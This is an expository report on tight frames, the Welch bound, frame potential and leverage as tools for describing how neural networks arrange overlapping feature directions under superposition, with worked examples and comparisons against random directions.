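# Tight frames and the geometry of features in neural networks

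## Feature directions and tight frames

Frame theory is the part of linear algebra that deals with sets of vectors that span a space and contain more vectors than a basis would. Engineers use it to remove noise from signals and to design codes that still work when some data is lost. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use it because a network seems to represent many more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The vectors for those properties then cannot all be perpendicular, so researchers want to know how they are arranged. One proposal is that they form a tight frame, which means that any vector in the space can be reconstructed from them by the same formula as from an orthonormal basis, up to a constant factor.

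### Activations, features and superposition

An artificial neural network is a chain of maps. Each map multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each number produced by the matrix step belongs to one neuron and is that neuron's activation for the given input. A layer of d neurons turns every input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a point in a d-dimensional space. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls this activation space.

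The coordinates of that space need not mean anything one by one. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many respond to unrelated mixtures. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, take directions as the meaningful units instead. Feature i, say "this text is about the sea", has a feature direction w_i, a vector in activation space. If the n features are present with strengths x_1, …, x_n, the activation vector is

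h = x_1 w_1 + … + x_n w_n = Wx,

where W is the d×n matrix with the w_i as its columns. The classic support for this picture comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen".

A feature can be a very nonlinear function of the input, as when the pixels of a picture determine whether it contains a dog's snout. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, is linear. Even that is an assumption, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues point to recent work on features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, which they admit is slightly circular.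 Without a settled definition, measurements on real networks are difficult because the number of features n is unknown, even though the architecture gives the dimension d.

In a d-dimensional space, a network could give each of up to d features its own perpendicular direction and read it without interference from the others. If there are n > d features, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Superposition means using overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions, and the ratio n/d is called the load.

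Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colour. Suppose a network has two dimensions for the three features red, green and blue, and uses

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2),

three unit vectors at 120° to one another. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) goes to the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) goes to the same point, because 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 in the first coordinate and the second coordinate cancels. From the activation vector alone the two colours are indistinguishable. The cause is that w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0, so adding equal amounts of all three colours leaves h where it was.

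Sparsity removes this ambiguity. A list of strengths is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Suppose that no more than two of the three features are ever present at once and that strengths are never negative. The smallest entry in every list is then zero. Any two lists that give the same h differ by the same amount in every entry, so if both have zero as their smallest entry, they must be identical. Every colour in the restricted palette therefore has its own point. The restricted palette excludes salmon and white, which need all three features.

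Sparsity also reduces interference between features. The simplest readout for feature i is the inner product w_i·h. With red alone at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The last two are interference, false signals that red produces in the readouts of inactive features, and a ReLU removes them because they are negative. With red and green both at strength 1, h = (1/2, √3/2) and the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so each active feature is read at half its true strength. Sparse features are rarely active together, so they rarely interfere in this way, and Elhage and colleagues argue that for very sparse features the benefit of representing more of them can outweigh the interference.

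Feature directions need not overlap as much in a real network as they do in the plane. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below some small fixed value grows exponentially with d. Results in compressed sensing also show that one can often recover a vector known to be sparse from a projection into fewer dimensions.

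### Frames and their two matrices

The vectors w_1, …, w_n form a frame for d-dimensional space if there are constants 0 < A ≤ B such that

A‖h‖² ≤ Σ_i (h·w_i)² ≤ B‖h‖²

for every vector h. The sum in the middle is the total energy of the readouts, and A and B are the frame bounds. The lower bound rules out blind spots: a nonzero h perpendicular to every w_i would make the sum zero. In finite dimensions nothing else can go wrong, so a frame is simply a spanning set, as Casazza and Lynch (2015), in *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications*, prove. Repeated vectors and even zero vectors are allowed. Duffin and Schaeffer introduced the concept in 1952 for a problem about non-harmonic Fourier series. Their idea was to weaken Parseval's identity, by which the squared coefficients of a vector in an orthonormal basis add up to its squared length.

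Two square matrices made from W carry most of the information. The Gram matrix G = WᵀW is n×n, with the inner product w_i·w_j in row i and column j, so squared lengths stand on the diagonal and overlaps everywhere else. The frame operator S = WWᵀ, the sum of all the w_i w_iᵀ, is d×d and acts on activation vectors:

Sh = Σ_i (h·w_i) w_i.

To compute Sh, we take the dot product of h with each feature direction w_i, then add up the directions, weighted by these dot products. Since h·Sh = Σ_i (h·w_i)², the best possible frame bounds are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (Morgenshtern and Bölcskei, 2011) proves this result for infinite dimensions as well.

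S and G have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose Gv = λv with λ ≠ 0 and v ≠ 0. Then

S(Wv) = WWᵀWv = W(Gv) = λ(Wv),

and Wv is not zero, because ‖Wv‖² = v·Gv = λ‖v‖². So Wv is an eigenvector of S with the same eigenvalue, and Wᵀ takes eigenvectors of S back to G in the same way. For a frame, all d eigenvalues of S are positive, and G has those d values together with n − d zeros.

Renumbering the features changes G but not S. It replaces W by WP, where P is a permutation matrix, so G becomes PᵀGP, which has the same entries in different places, while S becomes WPPᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ = S. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prefer S in *Spectral Superposition* because the numbering is arbitrary and a description of the features' geometry should not depend on it.

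However, the calculation uses only PPᵀ = I, so it holds for every orthogonal n×n matrix, not just for permutations. Such a matrix can turn one set of directions into a quite different one, so two sets with the same S can have very different overlaps, and finding those overlaps requires G.

### Tight frames, and what they keep of an orthonormal basis

A frame is tight if A = B. All eigenvalues of S are then equal, and S = A·I. The colour triangle is the standard small example. The first diagonal entry of S is the sum of the squared first coordinates, 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2. The second is 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2, and the off-diagonal entry is 0 − √3/4 + √3/4 = 0. So S = 3/2·I. The Gram matrix is:

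| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| green | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| blue | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 3/2, 3/2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1, 1), the same combination that made dark red and salmon coincide.

The vectors of a tight frame determine its constant A. The diagonal entries of S add up to Σ‖w_i‖², so A = Σ‖w_i‖²/d, which for unit vectors is n/d, the load. A tight frame with A = 1 is called a Parseval frame, and dividing every vector of a tight frame by √A produces one. This rescaling appears in *Operators and POVMs generated by Parseval frames* (2026). An equiangular tight frame (ETF) is a tight frame of unit vectors in which every pair has the same absolute inner product. The triangle is an ETF with the common value 1/2. Every simplex, meaning a set of d + 1 equally spaced unit vectors in d dimensions, is also an ETF.

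Being an ETF is a much stronger property than being tight. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) form a tight frame with S = 2·I, even though features 1 and 2 have the same direction. Tightness means that the vectors together cover the space evenly, but it doesn't limit how close two of them can be.

An orthonormal basis e_1, …, e_d has two convenient properties. It rebuilds a vector from its readouts, h = Σ_i (h·e_i) e_i, and it preserves energy. A tight frame has both, up to the constant:

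h = (1/A) Σ_i (h·w_i) w_i and Σ_i (h·w_i)² = A‖h‖².

The first condition is S = A·I written out, and the second follows by taking the inner product with h. Casazza and Lynch list them as equivalent, so the frame is tight if either one holds for every h. For the triangle and h = (1, 0), the readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The weighted sum w_1 − ½w_2 − ½w_3 is (3/2, 0), and two thirds of that is h. The squared readouts add up to 3/2, which equals A‖h‖².

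Reconstruction is possible with any frame, but it generally requires the inverse of the frame operator S: h = Σ_i (h·S⁻¹w_i) w_i. The vector that reads feature i is S⁻¹w_i, which depends on all the other features. In a tight frame, S⁻¹ is division by A, so each feature can be read using its own direction.

By Naimark's theorem, n vectors form a Parseval frame for a d-dimensional space exactly when they are the orthogonal projection of an orthonormal basis of some n-dimensional space that contains it. To prove this, note that a Parseval frame satisfies WWᵀ = I, so the d rows of W are orthonormal vectors in n dimensions. We can add n − d rows to complete W to an orthogonal n×n matrix, whose columns form an orthonormal basis. Deleting the added coordinates projects column i to w_i. Conversely, deleting rows from an orthogonal matrix leaves orthonormal rows, so the columns of the remaining matrix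 form a Parseval frame.

To do this for the triangle, multiply its vectors by √(2/3) and give each a third coordinate of 1/√3:

(√(2/3), 0, 1/√3), (−1/√6, 1/√2, 1/√3), (−1/√6, −1/√2, 1/√3).

Each vector has length 1, and each pair has inner product −1/3 + 1/3 = 0. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei carry out the same construction with the triangle in another position. The result is what you see when you look at the corner of a cube along its long diagonal, where the three perpendicular edges appear to be 120° apart. Naimark's original theorem was far more general and concerned operator-valued measures. According to *Unitary systems, wavelet sets, and operator-theoretic interpolation of wavelets and frames*, the version for frames is probably its simplest special case.

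The theorem makes precise a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that a network in superposition noisily simulates a larger network in which no features interfere. Every matrix W is the image of n perpendicular axes under some linear map. Tightness means that this map is an orthogonal projection up to scale, so it does not stretch some directions of activation space more than others.

### What an overcomplete set gives up

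More than d vectors in d dimensions cannot be linearly independent, so the coefficients of h are not unique. Adding to x any list that W sends to zero leaves h = Wx unchanged. Among all the lists that produce a given h, the frame coefficients c_i = (h·w_i)/A have the smallest sum of squares, because any other such list b satisfies Σb_i² = Σc_i² + Σ(c_i − b_i)². Casazza and Lynch credit this result to Duffin and Schaeffer.

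The coefficients with the smallest sum of squares are not necessarily the sparsest. For the dark red at h = (1/3, 0), the frame coefficients are (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), with a sum of squares of 2/27, while the true strengths (1/3, 0, 0) have 3/27 (own arithmetic). Both lists reconstruct h, but the frame coefficients assign nonzero values to two colours that are absent. Every tight frame can reconstruct activation vectors perfectly, but finding out which features were active is a different task that needs sparsity and usually a nonlinearity such as the ReLU.

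A tight frame of n unit vectors in d dimensions has A = n/d, so A = 1 only when n = d, and the frame is then an orthonormal basis with no spare vectors. Spare vectors make a frame robust to losing one. If any vector is removed from the triangle, the other two still span the plane, whereas a basis that loses a vector no longer spans the whole space.

### Tight in parts

Ivanov and colleagues use an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in the horizontal plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The triangle contributes 3/2 to each of the two horizontal diagonal entries of S and the pair contributes 2 to the vertical one, so S is diagonal with eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2 and 2. The Gram matrix G has two diagonal blocks, the table above and a 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, and zeros elsewhere. Its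 eigenvalues are 3/2, 3/2, 2, 0 and 0. Shuffling the five columns of W hides the blocks in G but leaves S, and therefore the division into a plane and a line, unchanged.

The frame bounds here are 3/2 and 2, so the set is not tight. Applying the tight reconstruction formula anyway, with the average eigenvalue 5/3 for A, would shrink horizontal vectors to 9/10 of their length and stretch vertical ones to 6/5 (own arithmetic). However, the triangle is tight within its plane, the pair is tight within its line, and neither group interferes with the other. Each eigenvalue is its group's load, the number of features per dimension, which is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair. Shortening heads and tails to length √3/2 would make the whole set tight, since 2 × 3/4 = 3/2, without changing any angles. Tightness therefore depends on the lengths of the feature directions as well as their arrangement.

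### The claim

One hypothesis is that training drives feature directions towards tight frames. Ivanov and colleagues argue that in toy networks whose features have used up the available dimensions, each feature collapses into a single eigenspace of S, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame, as in the last example. A stronger version of the hypothesis is that the whole set of features is tight. ETFs have also appeared in the final weight matrix of certain classifiers after very long training, which gives some support from outside the toy setting. But Elhage and colleagues, whose small networks produced triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Random directions can also come close to a tight frame. For a unit vector w in a uniformly random direction, the average of wwᵀ is I/d, so the frame operator of n random directions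 averages (n/d)·I, exactly the value for a tight frame. At high load, we should therefore expect a frame operator close to a multiple of the identity even without any learned structure. Evidence for the hypothesis has to show eigenvalues more nearly equal, or overlaps more even, than random directions would give.

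## How little interference a packing of directions can have

For unit feature directions, the interference between features i and j is their overlap w_i·w_j, an off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix G. Tight frames minimize the average squared overlap, but they don't necessarily keep the largest one small. A tight frame can even contain the same direction twice, which gives an overlap of 1.

### Average interference

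The frame potential of a set of vectors is the sum of all their squared inner products:

FP(W) = Σ_ij (w_i·w_j)².

This is the sum of the squared entries of G, which equals tr G², the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The frame operator S has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the frame potential is also the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d of S. For unit vectors these have average n/d, and

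FP(W) = n²/d + Σ_k (λ_k − n/d)².

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only if every eigenvalue equals n/d. So FP(W) ≥ n²/d, with equality exactly for tight frames. Datta, Howard and Cochran give essentially this argument in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) and credit the inequality to a 1974 paper by L. R. Welch on signals for communication channels.

The frame potential includes n diagonal terms, each equal to 1, which are not interference. Subtracting them and dividing by the n(n−1) ordered pairs gives the interference floor:

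mean squared overlap ≥ (n²/d − n)/(n(n−1)) = (n−d)/(d(n−1)).

For the colour triangle the floor is 1/4, the square of its overlap of 1/2. As n grows with d fixed, the floor rises towards 1/d. So in a thousand dimensions, the root-mean-square interference need not exceed about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, even with a very large number of features.

A tight frame of n unit vectors exists whenever n ≥ d, so the floor can always be reached. *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (Mixon, Needham and colleagues, 2021) points to a short construction that takes d suitable rows of the n×n real Fourier matrix and rescales the columns to length 1.

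In 2003 Benedetto and Fickus proved that every local minimum of the frame potential on the set of unit vectors is a global minimum, so a search by small steps can't get trapped in a worse local minimum. They compared the vectors to electric charges on a sphere, which push each other apart until they come to rest. With real electric repulsion, the charges can also come to rest in arrangements that are not the best one, and the number of these arrangements seems to grow exponentially with the number of charges.

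Ambrus (2014), in *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames*, gives a compact version of the proof. Turning one vector w_i towards a perpendicular unit vector v changes the frame potential at the rate 4v·Sw_i. At a local minimum this rate must be zero for every such v, so Sw_i is a multiple of w_i. Every feature direction is therefore an eigenvector of S. Directions that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame for their eigenspace, and directions with different eigenvalues are perpendicular.

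Suppose at least two groups have different eigenvalues, and consider the group with the largest eigenvalue, λ. This eigenvalue is the group's load and exceeds 1, so the group has more vectors than dimensions and some nontrivial combination Σ c_i w_i of them is zero. If we tilt each w_i in the group by the angle c_iδ towards a single vector from a group with a smaller eigenvalue μ, the frame potential changes to leading order by −2δ²(λ−μ)Σc_i². This change is negative, so the starting point was not a local minimum.

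For example, the five features rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails from the previous section have eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2 and 2, so their frame potential is 8.5, slightly above the bound of 25/3 ≈ 8.33. Tilting heads and tails each by an angle δ towards rock changes the frame potential to 8.5 − 2 sin²δ + 8 sin⁴δ, which is below 8.5 for any small nonzero δ (own arithmetic). So if a network with unit-length features settles into groups of unequal load, its loss must depend on something other than the frame potential.

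Mixon and colleagues also show, for complex vectors, that following the gradient of the frame potential downhill leads to a tight frame from almost every starting point. Training on a loss that depended only on the average squared overlap of unit directions would therefore almost always produce a tight frame.

The floor also holds for linear readouts that do not use the feature directions themselves. Let R be any n×d matrix whose row r_i reads feature i, and let M = RW, so that M_ij is the response of readout i to feature j. Suppose each readout has unit gain, M_ii = 1, so it responds to its own feature at full strength. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the mean squared off-diagonal entry of M is still at least (n−d)/(d(n−1)).

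The reason is that M has trace n but rank at most d. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the column space of M, so that PM = M, and write ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

n = tr M = tr(PM) ≤ ‖P‖‖M‖ ≤ √d·‖M‖,

so the squared entries of M add up to at least n²/d, as before.

Without the condition on the gain, the floor would be meaningless, because shrinking R shrinks all the interference. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with the triangle, read at gains of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest false signal is only 1/20, but each false signal is still half as large as the true signal in the same readout.

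### The worst pair

The largest of several numbers is at least their average. Applied to the squared overlaps, this gives a lower bound on the coherence μ:

μ ≥ √((n−d)/(d(n−1))).

This is the Welch bound, although some authors use that name for the inequality FP ≥ n²/d. Equality holds only for an ETF, because the average squared overlap must equal its lower bound, which makes the frame tight, and the largest must equal the average, which makes all the overlaps the same size.

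Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, trace the two goals back to two definitions of an orthonormal basis. The first is a set of unit vectors that rebuilds every h from the readouts h·e_i, which generalises to tight frames. The second is a spanning set of unit vectors with no overlaps, which generalises to a set whose largest overlap is as small as possible. With more vectors than dimensions, the two generalisations usually give different sets, partly because ETFs, which satisfy both, are rare. For example, n real vectors in d dimensions cannot reach the Welch bound when n > d(d+1)/2.

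The five vectors of a regular pentagon in the plane form a tight frame but do not reach the Welch bound. Neighbouring vectors are 72° apart and have overlap 0.309. The remaining pairs are 144° apart and have overlap −0.809. Each kind makes up half the pairs, so the mean squared overlap is (0.0955 + 0.6545)/2 = 0.375. This equals the floor (5−2)/(2·4), so the frame is tight. Its coherence is 0.809, above the Welch bound of √0.375 ≈ 0.612, because no ETF of five vectors exists in the plane.

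No five vectors in the plane have lower coherence than the pentagon. Five lines through the origin divide 180° into five angles, so two of the lines are at most 36° apart and overlap by at least cos 36° = 0.809. The Welch bound is lower than this because it comes from an average. Welch proved a bound for each whole number k, using the sum of the overlaps, each raised to the power 2k. The bound for k = 2 raises the limit for five vectors in the plane only to 0.639 (own arithmetic). According to Datta and colleagues, the bounds for higher k are informative only when n is much larger than d.

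Combining an orthonormal basis with the three vectors of the colour triangle gives another set of five unit vectors in the plane. The two frame operators add up to I + 3/2·I = 5/2·I, so this set is tight too. Its mean squared overlap is again 0.375, even though the red vector, w_1 = (1, 0), equals the first basis vector (own arithmetic).

| Five unit vectors in the plane | Mean squared overlap | Coherence |
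|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.375 | 0.809 |
| Orthonormal basis and triangle | 0.375 | 1 |
| Lower bound for any five | 0.375 | 0.612 (Welch), 0.809 (true minimum) |

Both columns count overlaps of −0.809 and +0.809 as equally harmful, which overstates the pentagon's interference in a network with a ReLU. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative readouts, and the largest false signal left is 0.309. Average squared overlap and coherence measure linear interference, so a set with mediocre values for them can still work well with a nonlinear readout.

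Minimising the largest overlap does not guarantee tightness either. Strohmer and Heath mention five vectors in three dimensions whose coherence, 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, is the smallest possible. All their overlaps have that size, so their mean squared overlap is 1/5, which is above the floor of 1/6, and the set is not tight. For seven vectors in three dimensions, the arrangement with the smallest coherence is tight but not equiangular. For five vectors in two complex dimensions, *On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames* (2016) presents two sets with the same optimal coherence, only one of which is tight.

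### Tight frames with identical directions

The mixture of a basis and a triangle repeated one direction. In the extreme case every direction repeats, as in the doubled basis of the previous section. Taking k copies of an orthonormal basis gives n = kd vectors with S = k·I. Each vector overlaps completely with its k−1 copies and is orthogonal to the rest, so the mean squared overlap is (k−1)/(n−1), which is the floor for this n.

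Borobia and colleagues use this example to argue that reaching the minimum average interference doesn't show that an arrangement is useful. If features 1 and d+1 have the same direction, they produce the same activation vectors, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart, even when features are sparse. The average interference is minimal only because each feature's perfect separation from most others offsets its total confusion with a few.

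The frame potential is the same for this set as for a well-spread one because it adds up squares, and 2 is the borderline exponent. Four vectors in the plane can form two copies of a basis, or their lines can be spaced 45° apart. For the two copies, the sum of |w_i·w_j|^p over the six pairs is 2 for every p, since two pairs coincide and the other four are perpendicular. For the evenly spaced lines, the sum is 4·2^(−p/2), which is 2.83 for p = 1, exactly 2 for p = 2, and 1 for p = 4 (own arithmetic). The two copies therefore have the smaller sum when p is below 2 and the larger sum when p is above 2.

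Repeated directions minimise the sum for exponents below 2 in general, not just for four vectors. In the plane, copies of an orthonormal basis minimise it for every even n and every p between 0 and 2, and for odd n the minimisers approach such copies as n grows, according to *Phase transitions for the minimizers of the p^th frame potentials in R^2* (2022). *Minimization of the Probabilistic p-frame Potential* (2011) gives the corresponding result in any dimension for probability distributions over directions instead of finite lists. Which arrangement a training process favours could depend on how steeply its loss rises with the size of the interference. If small false signals raise the loss almost as much as large ones, the loss is lower when the interference is concentrated in a few pairs, but if large ones raise it far more, spreading the interference out is better.

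In *On the Search for Tight Frames of Low Coherence*, Chen, Hardin and Saff (2020) replace the squared overlap with a steeper penalty, 1/(1 − (w_i·w_j)²)^(s/2), which is infinite when two vectors are equal or opposite. They prove that for sufficiently large s and n, the minimisers are well separated and nearly tight. Tightness and separation are therefore compatible to a good approximation, but the penalty has to enforce separation explicitly because tightness does not guarantee it.

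In *Reframing Neural Networks*, Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021) used the frame potential as a stand-in for coherence in neural networks. They treated all the weights of a deep image classifier as one large frame, whose pattern of zeros depends on how the layers are connected. They then computed the smallest frame potential that each architecture allows and found that it correlated with validation error. Because this minimum depends only on the architecture, the result doesn't show how a trained network arranges its features. The frame potential also gives only a lower bound on coherence, so a low value allows low coherence but doesn't guarantee it, as the copied basis shows.

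### Leverage and the best linear readout

So far each feature's own direction has served as its readout. If the frame is not tight, another linear readout may have less interference. Borobia and colleagues calculate the least interference that any linear readout can have for a given W.

Fix a feature i and look for a vector r with r·w_i = 1 that minimises the total squared interference Σ_{j≠i} (r·w_j)². The sum over all j, including i, is r·Sr, so the quantity to minimise is r·Sr − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the vectors S^(1/2)r and S^(−1/2)w_i,

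1 = (r·w_i)² ≤ (r·Sr)(w_i·S⁻¹w_i).

The last factor is the leverage of feature i, h_i = w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i, where the subscript distinguishes it from the activation vector h. The smallest possible interference is therefore 1/h_i − 1, and the readout r_i = S⁻¹w_i/h_i achieves it. Borobia and colleagues note that this is a classical calculation, which Capon used in 1969 to make an array of sensors receive signals from one direction while suppressing those from elsewhere.

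The leverage of any nonzero feature is greater than 0 and at most 1. A feature with leverage 1 has a dimension to itself and has no interference. At leverage 1/2, the squared interference from all other features adds up to at least 1, which is the square of the feature's own signal. The leverages of all features add up to tr(S⁻¹WWᵀ) = tr I = d, the number of available dimensions, so a larger share for one feature leaves less for the others.

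Adding the minimum 1/h_i − 1 over all features and dividing by n(n−1) gives the least mean squared interference for this particular W. Its ratio to the floor is

R_geom = d/(n(n−d)) · (Σ_i 1/h_i − n).

To see when this equals 1, let c = d/n be the average leverage and expand a square:

Σ_i (h_i − c)²/(c²h_i) = Σ_i h_i/c² − 2n/c + Σ_i 1/h_i = Σ_i 1/h_i − n²/d.

The last step uses Σ_i h_i = d and c = d/n. Substituting it into the definition gives

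R_geom = 1 + d/(n(n−d)) · Σ_i (h_i − c)²/(c²h_i).

Everything after the 1 measures how far the leverages are from their average, so the excess over the floor comes entirely from uneven leverage. Features with small leverage count more because h_i is in the denominator.

In the example with five features, rock, paper and scissors have leverage 2/3 each, and heads and tails have 1/2 each. The five leverages add up to 3, the number of dimensions. Their reciprocals add up to 8.5, which is 3.5 more than the number of features, so R_geom = 3/(5·2) × 3.5 = 1.05 (own arithmetic). With the best linear readout, this arrangement has 5 per cent more interference than the best arrangement of five features in three dimensions.

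### Even leverage is not tightness

It is tempting to read R_geom = 1 as a sign of a tight frame. However, every frame becomes tight after a suitable linear map. Let S^(−1/2) be the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is S⁻¹. Then

(S^(−1/2)W)(S^(−1/2)W)ᵀ = S^(−1/2)SS^(−1/2) = I,

so S^(−1/2)W is a Parseval frame whatever the original frame was. Its columns generally differ in length even if those of W do not, as Strohmer and Heath point out. The squared length of column i is w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i, the leverage. R_geom therefore equals 1 when the columns have equal lengths after this correction, and it is blind to how much correction was necessary. Any invertible linear map of activation space, however much it stretches some directions, leaves all the leverages and hence R_geom unchanged.

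Five unit vectors can be arranged like the ribs of an umbrella, evenly spaced around a vertical axis and all at the same angle to it. By symmetry they have the same leverage, 3/5, so R_geom = 1 however far the umbrella is open. The frame is tight at only one opening, where the squared vertical component of each vector is 1/3. If the umbrella closes until the squared component is 0.9, the five directions nearly coincide, with overlaps of 0.93 and 0.82, and S has eigenvalues 0.25, 0.25 and 4.5. When each feature is read with its own direction, the mean squared interference is 0.769, which is 4.6 times the floor of 1/6. The best linear readout still reaches the floor, because it undoes the squeezing of the vectors toward the axis (own arithmetic).

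That correction also amplifies noise, which R_geom does not measure. The readout vectors have length 2.1 for the nearly closed umbrella and length 1 at the tight opening, so any noise in the activation vector is about twice as strong in the nearly closed umbrella's readouts.

A tight frame can also have R_geom above 1 if its vectors have unequal lengths. In the previous section, shortening heads and tails to √3/2 made the five-feature set tight. But their leverage is still 1/2 and that of the other three features is still 2/3, so R_geom is still 1.05. In a tight frame, the leverage of each vector is ‖w_i‖²/A, which is even only if all vectors have the same length. A tight frame of unit vectors always has R_geom = 1, but a set with R_geom = 1 need not be a tight frame of unit vectors.

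Borobia and colleagues split the interference of any unit-gain readout, relative to the floor, into two factors. R_geom depends only on the feature directions and their lengths. R_readout is the interference of the readout in use divided by the least interference those directions allow. For the nearly closed umbrella read with its own directions, R_geom is 1 and R_readout is 4.6. A study that uses the best linear readout has R_readout = 1 by construction, so a total close to 1 in such a study is evidence only of even leverage.

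### What random directions give

For a uniformly random unit vector w_i, the average of w_iw_iᵀ is I/d, as in the previous section. Its expected squared overlap with an independent unit vector w_j is therefore w_jᵀ(I/d)w_j = 1/d. Dividing by the floor gives

(1/d) · d(n−1)/(n−d) = (n−1)/(n−d).

This is the expected ratio for random unit directions that serve as their own readouts. In high dimensions, it depends almost entirely on the load. The frame potential formula also gives the typical spread of the eigenvalues of S as a fraction of their mean, which is √((d−1)/n), or about one over the square root of the load. All values are this report's own calculations.

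| Load n/d | Mean squared overlap of random directions, relative to the floor | Spread of the eigenvalues of S, relative to their mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 16 | 1.07 | 25% |
| 64 | 1.016 | 12.5% |

At load 2, a network whose features reach the floor has half the interference that random directions would have. At load 64, random directions have only 1.6 per cent more interference than the floor, so features that close to it are arranged no better than chance.

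The small difference between a tight frame and a random set is still measurable if the directions are known exactly, though knowing them that well is most of the practical difficulty. For a single random draw, the mean squared overlap typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of only about 2/n (own arithmetic). With tens of thousands of features, a ratio of 1.000 would be clear evidence of a tight frame, since chance gives 1.016. The difference is easier to see in the eigenvalues of S, which would all be equal in the tight frame but would vary by about an eighth of their mean in the random set.

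Even this difference nearly disappears when the best linear readout replaces the feature's own direction. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random sets of unit vectors, at loads from 4.5 to 85.3, and found values of R_geom between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Leverages in these sets varied by 0.5 to 2 per cent of their mean. This variation has little effect because, by the identity for R_geom, a small relative spread v raises R_geom above 1 by only about v²·n/(n−d). A spread of 2 per cent at load 4.5 therefore gives an R_geom of 1.0005 (own arithmetic). A trained network or dictionary with R_geom near 1 has to be compared with a random set of the same n and d, as Borobia and colleagues did for released dictionaries.

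At high load, random directions have almost the same average interference as an ETF, but their coherence, the largest overlap between any two of them, is far higher. For example, 65,536 random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions have a load of 64. A typical pair overlaps by around 1/√1024 ≈ 0.031, which is also about the Welch bound. But there are about two billion pairs, and the largest overlap among them will be roughly 0.19, some six times the typical one (own arithmetic). An ETF of this size, if one exists, would have no overlap above 0.031.

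## Symmetric arrangements: which are tight and which exist

So far, we have checked whether a set of directions is tight by computing its frame operator S. We can skip this calculation for very symmetric sets, because enough symmetry forces S to be a multiple of the identity.

### When symmetry forces tightness

A symmetry of a set of vectors is an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation or a reflection, that maps the set to itself. The orbit of a vector under a group of such matrices is the set of its images. For example, the colour triangle is the orbit of (1, 0) under the rotations by 0°, 120° and 240°. A group is irreducible if the only subspaces it maps to themselves are {0} and the whole space. Equivalently, the images of every nonzero vector span the space, since the group maps their span to itself.

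Vale and Waldron (2004), in *The Vertices of the Platonic Solids are Tight Frames*, prove that every orbit of a nonzero vector under a finite irreducible group is a tight frame. Let U be any matrix in the group. It only permutes the feature directions, so UW = WP for some permutation matrix P, and

USUᵀ = WPPᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ = S.

Therefore US = SU. Since S is symmetric, it has an eigenvector v, with Sv = λv. Then S(Uv) = U(Sv) = λ(Uv), so every image Uv is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The images span the space, so S = λI.

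This proof works for any frame that the group maps to itself, even one that combines several orbits of different lengths. *Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014) gives the theorem in this form and adds that the vectors sum to zero. Every symmetry leaves their sum unchanged, so a nonzero sum would span a line that the group maps to itself, which is impossible in two or more dimensions.

Vale and Waldron trace the result to Schönhardt, who showed that if you project a vector in the plane onto each side of a regular polygon, the projections average to half the vector. Brauer and Coxeter generalised this to irreducible groups in 1940, twelve years before Duffin and Schaeffer introduced frames.

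For n ≥ 3, the n vertices of a regular polygon form a tight frame with A = n/2. This follows because rotation by 360°/n generates an irreducible group, since a rotation maps a line through the origin to itself only if its angle is a multiple of 180°.

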